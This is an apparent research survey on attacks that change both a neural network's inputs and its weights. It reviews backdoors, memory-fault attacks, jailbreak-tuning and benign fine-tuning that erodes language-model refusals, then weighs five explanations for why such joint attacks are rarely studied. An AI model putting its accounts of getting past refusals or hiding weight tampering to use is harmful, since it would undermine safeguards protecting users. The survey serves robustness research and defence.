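The prediction is a pattern across the tested models, though, and doesn't follow from the definitions. Robustness to weight changes alone doesn't imply robustness to input changes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. The same models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so a tampering test alone would have made them look safer than they were.

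Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) come closer to a joint attack in *Jailbreak-Tuning* than work that only compares input attacks with weight attacks. They study fine-tuning on examples that contain a jailbreak, a prompt style designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks that worked best as prompts also tended to make fine-tuning more damaging. They conclude that weaknesses to input changes and to weight changes are linked. This agrees with the few shared factors that Che and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the combination.

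Weights can also change without bad intent. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). A company that adapts a model for customer service may then expose it to hostile prompts from the public. This case fits the definition with a shared weight change and separate input changes, because all users get the same altered weights and each chooses a prompt after the change. The company would have to repeat the original developer's prompt tests on the adapted model.

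## Survey evidence: why joint attacks are rarely studied

Backdoors, which change both inputs and weights, are a commonly studied form of joint attack, so the claim that joint attacks are understudied is accurate only for another form. In that form, an attacker slightly changes the weights and makes a separate small change to each input while the network is in use, choosing both changes to be as harmful as their budgets allow. There is decent evidence that this form is rarely studied, but much weaker evidence about why.

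### What the researchers themselves reported

Pang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that earlier work had "intensively studied the two attack vectors separately" and that the connections between them were poorly understood. Tsai and colleagues made the same observation a few months later and called studying either perturbation alone "myopic and incomplete".

Researchers have an incentive to describe a gap that their own work fills, so these statements need outside support, and the two papers' reference lists provide some. The 55 references in Pang and colleagues' paper cover backdoors and poisoned training data but not memory faults. The 22 in Tsai and colleagues' paper include two attacks based on memory faults, but not BadNets (2017) or TrojanNN (2018), the two backdoor attacks that Pang and colleagues use as their main examples. The lists share six works: five standard papers on adversarial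 inputs and one general review. The two groups were therefore drawing on different research about altered weights, although they worked on closely related problems at almost the same time.

A month after the paper on joint perturbations, the same group returned to weight changes alone in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, which calls input perturbations "another scenario".

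### Who was first

Tsai and colleagues describe their study as the first, to the best of their knowledge, to consider simultaneous adversarial perturbations of inputs and weights. The claim as worded is wrong, because at least three works from 2020 did so, and the paper cites none of them.

| Work | Date | Input change | Weight change | When both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | April 2020 | Any input in a region | Any weights in a box | During use |
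| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | April 2020 | The worst within a norm ball | The worst within a fraction of each layer's norm | During training |
| Pang and colleagues | November 2020 | Chosen within a norm ball | Chosen within a limit on side effects | During use |
| Tsai and colleagues | February 2021 | The worst within an $\ell_\infty$ ball | The worst within an $\ell_\infty$ ball | During use |

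Somebody searching for joint attacks could easily miss the work by Wicker and colleagues. Their certificates for weight boxes meet the joint definition, but they present their subject as the safety of Bayesian networks under input perturbations, and they use the weight box only as a step towards calculating a probability.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* is a more obvious omission, since its abstract describes a "double-perturbation mechanism" that adversarially perturbs inputs and weights. The paper also discusses an earlier attempt by Prabhu and colleagues (2019) to measure the loss on adversarial inputs as the weights change. They kept the inputs calculated for the original weights, which severely underestimates the loss because those inputs are no longer the worst ones once the weights change.

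Pang and colleagues claim, more carefully, that theirs is the first systematic study of the two attacks in a unified framework. They acknowledge that backdoor attacks already used both.

The disputed claim seems to hold in a narrower form. Tsai and colleagues may well have been the first to set numerical limits on both input and weight perturbations, derive a margin bound for the two together, and measure a trained network's accuracy over a grid of those limits.

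### Surveys and taxonomies

The survey by Khalid and colleagues covers adversarial inputs and memory faults in separate sections. Its main table lists 41 attacks, 31 of which change the input of a trained network, and gives each attack a single type. BadNets and two other backdoor attacks appear under poisoning, although they also need a trigger in the input. The survey ends with three research directions, on defences against adversarial attacks, formal verification and protection against faults, none of which concerns an attacker who both changes the input and causes a fault.

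NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, divides attacks by six attacker capabilities and lists control of the model separately from control of the test inputs. It places attacks on model parameters in the training stage. The attacks it lists against deployed models change the inputs, overload the system or extract private information. It leaves attacks on the computing platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. If an attacker flipped bits in a running network and also perturbed its inputs, the taxonomy would therefore cover only the input perturbations.

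NIST also states that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, and it describes the research on backdoor defences as vast compared with that on other poisoning attacks. This is good evidence that joint attacks with a shared trigger are well studied. The taxonomy omits the other form of joint attack, which suggests that this form is uncommon. The omission doesn't show that nobody has studied it, because the taxonomy isn't meant to be exhaustive.

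Unlike surveys that separate input attacks from weight attacks, the one by Wu, Zhu and colleagues gives a general formula with variables for both the altered input and the altered weights, described in the section on definitions.

### Benchmarks and citations

The main benchmarks measure robustness to input changes. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard, both with and without extra training data. The method perturbs weights at every training step, but the leaderboard attacks only inputs, so the ranking doesn't measure robustness to weight changes. Verification is also biased toward input changes. An annual competition compares exact verifiers, and Wurm observes that the robustness problems researchers had previously classified by difficulty all assume a fixed network.

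Citation counts are weaker evidence that joint attacks are rarely studied. A university record of the paper by Tsai and colleagues, archived on 25 August 2026, listed seven citations in the Scopus publication database, or little more than one a year since the paper was published in February 2021. By comparison, NIST reported more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning on the main preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

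The low count means that few indexed publications built on the paper that named non-singular robustness. It doesn't measure the size of the topic, because Scopus misses many preprints and researchers can study joint perturbations without citing this paper. For example, Stutz and colleagues jointly attacked inputs and weights on CIFAR-10 as part of a study of flat minima.

### Which part of the topic is thin

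Three related topics each have a substantial literature: backdoors; training methods and generalisation theory for perturbations of both weights and inputs; and certification of Bayesian neural networks.

Few studies directly measure the worst-case joint robustness of a finished network. The clearest examples are the MNIST experiment by Tsai and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 measurement by Stutz and colleagues, and the attack by Yu and colleagues that makes a network less robust while preserving its accuracy. Pang and colleagues also use bounded input changes, but they limit the model change by its side effects. These studies use different weight budgets and measures of success, so nobody can combine their results into a general estimate.

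### Five explanations

No published study appears to have directly examined why joint attacks are rarely studied, for instance by asking researchers or tracing citations between fields. The facts behind the five explanations below are at least partly documented, but the claim that any of them has discouraged this research is an inference.

| Explanation | Documented fact | Would it also discourage research on weight changes alone? |
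|---|---|---|
| An attacker who can change the weights doesn't need to change the input | Attacks on weights succeed with unaltered inputs | No |
| Weight budgets have no natural unit | Published studies use incompatible budgets | Yes |
| Verification is harder with uncertain weights | Complexity proofs and small certified examples | Yes |
| The relevant fields publish in different places | Venues, terms and reference lists differ | Less |
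| No common benchmark exists | The main leaderboard attacks only inputs | Yes |

The last column matters because research on weight changes alone is active. An explanation that applies equally to that research can't by itself account for the shortage of joint studies, although it may contribute. The first and fourth explanations are therefore the most promising.

### If the attacker can already change the weights

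An attacker with unlimited access to the weights can make a network give any answer to any input, so changing the input as well adds nothing. The altered network makes errors on ordinary users' inputs without further work by the attacker. A joint attack requires access to the input as well as the weights, and access to the input may be harder to get. Khalid and colleagues consider manipulating a network's input very challenging in most practical cases, but they consider sensors and computing hardware in public places easy to reach.

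Pang and colleagues make part of this argument themselves. They call it "trivial" to force an error without changing the input if the attacker is allowed to change the model, but the altered model may also make errors on other inputs.

Two incidents that NIST describes fit the argument. In the first, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier so that other malicious emails would get through. In the second, someone uploaded many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which then misclassified the family. NIST doesn't mention any attempt to disguise the later emails or the ransomware. The parallel is imperfect because both attacks worked through training data rather than direct access to the weights, but the attackers still aimed to change the model so that the inputs they cared about would pass unaltered.

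If a weight budget is large enough to cause an error on its own, the network also fails the joint definition, whatever the input budget. The joint definition can therefore add information only for smaller weight budgets. For the 10-dimensional classifier in the definitions section, these are budgets below 1.

As a general explanation, though, the argument that access to the weights makes input changes pointless is weak, because researchers have studied backdoors extensively, and these attacks change both weights and inputs. A more plausible version is that attackers who can change the weights may prefer a backdoor to a separate small perturbation for each image, and researchers may have followed that preference. A backdoor's trigger, such as a sticker, works on many inputs without further calculation, whereas separate perturbations take more work and require precise control of the pixels.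 None of the works discussed here tests this explanation.

### Reasons to change the input anyway

The usual reason given for changing inputs as well as weights is concealment, because a routine accuracy test misses weight changes that cause errors only on altered inputs. But attackers can hide a weight-only attack too. Khalid and colleagues describe a version of Liu and colleagues' 2017 fault attack that changes only selected parameters, to limit the effect on other inputs. Zhao and colleagues' "fault sneaking attack" (2019) searches for the smallest parameter change that makes the network misclassify chosen images without changing how it classifies other specified images. An attacker who already has the exact image they want misclassified therefore doesn't need to alter it to conceal the attack.

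The reply is stronger if the attacker doesn't have the image yet. For example, the photograph a security camera takes tomorrow will differ from every photograph available today. A trigger lets the attacker decide later when the error should occur. The attacker could instead make the network misclassify a whole category of images, but those errors would be easier to notice. Changing the input can also reduce the side effects of changing the weights, as the experiments on poisoned models showed.

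An attacker with **limited write access** has another reason to change the input. In real memory, the attacker can flip only some bits, and a larger trigger in the input can make up for fewer flips. This reason doesn't apply if the attacker only wants to ruin the network and one available flip is enough, as it can be for weights stored in floating-point format. It also doesn't apply if the attacker controls the whole machine and can change the weights without limit. It is strongest for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer from an 8-bit network, can flip only a few bits, and can easily change the input. A public service that accepts uploaded images would make the input easy to change, even if a camera would be hard to reach.

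One attacker might control the inputs and another the weights. Pang and colleagues suggest that several adversaries could collude, but their threat model gives both capabilities to one adversary. If the attackers do collude, the joint definition treats them as one. If they don't, the weight changes aren't chosen to help the input attack, so the joint worst case overstates the danger. An ordinary input attack on the altered network would then be the better test. A joint certificate would still cover both situations, but it would be harder to obtain.

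The objection does not apply to unintended weight changes. Quantisation, memory drift and harmless fine-tuning can alter a network without giving the attacker access to its weights, so the attacker still has a reason to perturb the input. This is the best argument for studying inputs and weights together, although known or random weight changes, such as those from quantisation or chip noise, rarely call for a worst-case analysis of the weights.

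Research on Bayesian networks already treats the weights as random. Wicker and colleagues calculate a lower bound for the probability that the weights are safe, and *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds an upper bound by looking for boxes of unsafe weights. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack against one sampled set of weights, then checks whether the resulting input causes an unsafe output for every set of weights in the surrounding box. One such input is enough to count the whole box as unsafe. The method therefore handles changes to inputs and weights together without assuming that anybody tampered with the weights.

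The objection is therefore convincing when attackers can write freely to the weights and know their target inputs in advance. It is much less convincing when write access is limited, and it doesn't apply when the weights change by accident.

### Budgets, verification, separate fields and benchmarks

Weight perturbations have no natural budget, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers can still study joint attacks by choosing a limit, for example one relative to each layer's weights, as they already must when they study weight changes alone.

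The difficulty of verification explains the shortage of certificates better than the shortage of attacks, because attacks don't need exact verification. Joint PGD uses input and weight gradients, and backpropagation can calculate both in the same backward pass. Wurm's complexity proofs date from September 2026, so they can't have discouraged earlier work. But the underlying difficulty was already visible in 2020, when Wicker and colleagues noted that letting inputs and weights vary together turns each layer's linear step into a quadratic one.

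If every image gets its own weight change, an attack on a batch of 128 images needs 128 altered copies of the network. For ResNet-18, with 11.7 million weights at four bytes each, the copies take about 6 gigabytes of memory. A weight change shared by the whole batch needs only one altered copy, so memory can't explain the lack of experiments with shared changes.

Research on these perturbations is split between fields. Liu and colleagues published their fault attack at a conference on computer-aided design, and Zhao and colleagues published theirs at one on design automation. Pang and colleagues presented their work at a conference on computer security, Wicker and colleagues at one on uncertainty in AI, and Tsai and colleagues at one on signal processing. Wurm notes that researchers study weight faults separately as attacks, as a reliability problem, as an effect of analog hardware and as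 a question of robustness. The fields also use different terms, so "fault", "poisoned model", "weight interval" and "weight perturbation" can all describe a change to the same weights.

This explanation fits the joint case particularly well because joint research draws on several of these literatures at once. The two reference lists described above show how easily researchers can miss part of them. However, these lists come from only two papers, and Tsai and colleagues did cite both hardware conferences, so the fields are far from completely isolated from each other.

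Learning theory may also make joint attacks seem less necessary to study. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* proves that, on a given dataset, a suitable set of input changes can compensate for any small parameter change, and vice versa. The paper concludes that stability to one kind of change brings stability to the other. A reader could infer that testing one kind is enough, although the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who applies both at once, because each half of it starts from a single kind of perturbation.

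The lack of a common benchmark for joint attacks has been apparent for years. Pang and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by calling for a single robustness measure that accounts for both inputs and models, and the area score that Tsai and colleagues introduced a few months later could have served as one. A common benchmark would give researchers results to compare and a ranking to compete for. However, benchmarks usually appear in fields that already have many competing methods, so the lack of one may be as much a result of low interest as a cause. Adding a limit on weight perturbations to an established leaderboard would help to test this. If researchers then submitted many joint results, the lack of a benchmark was probably part of the problem.
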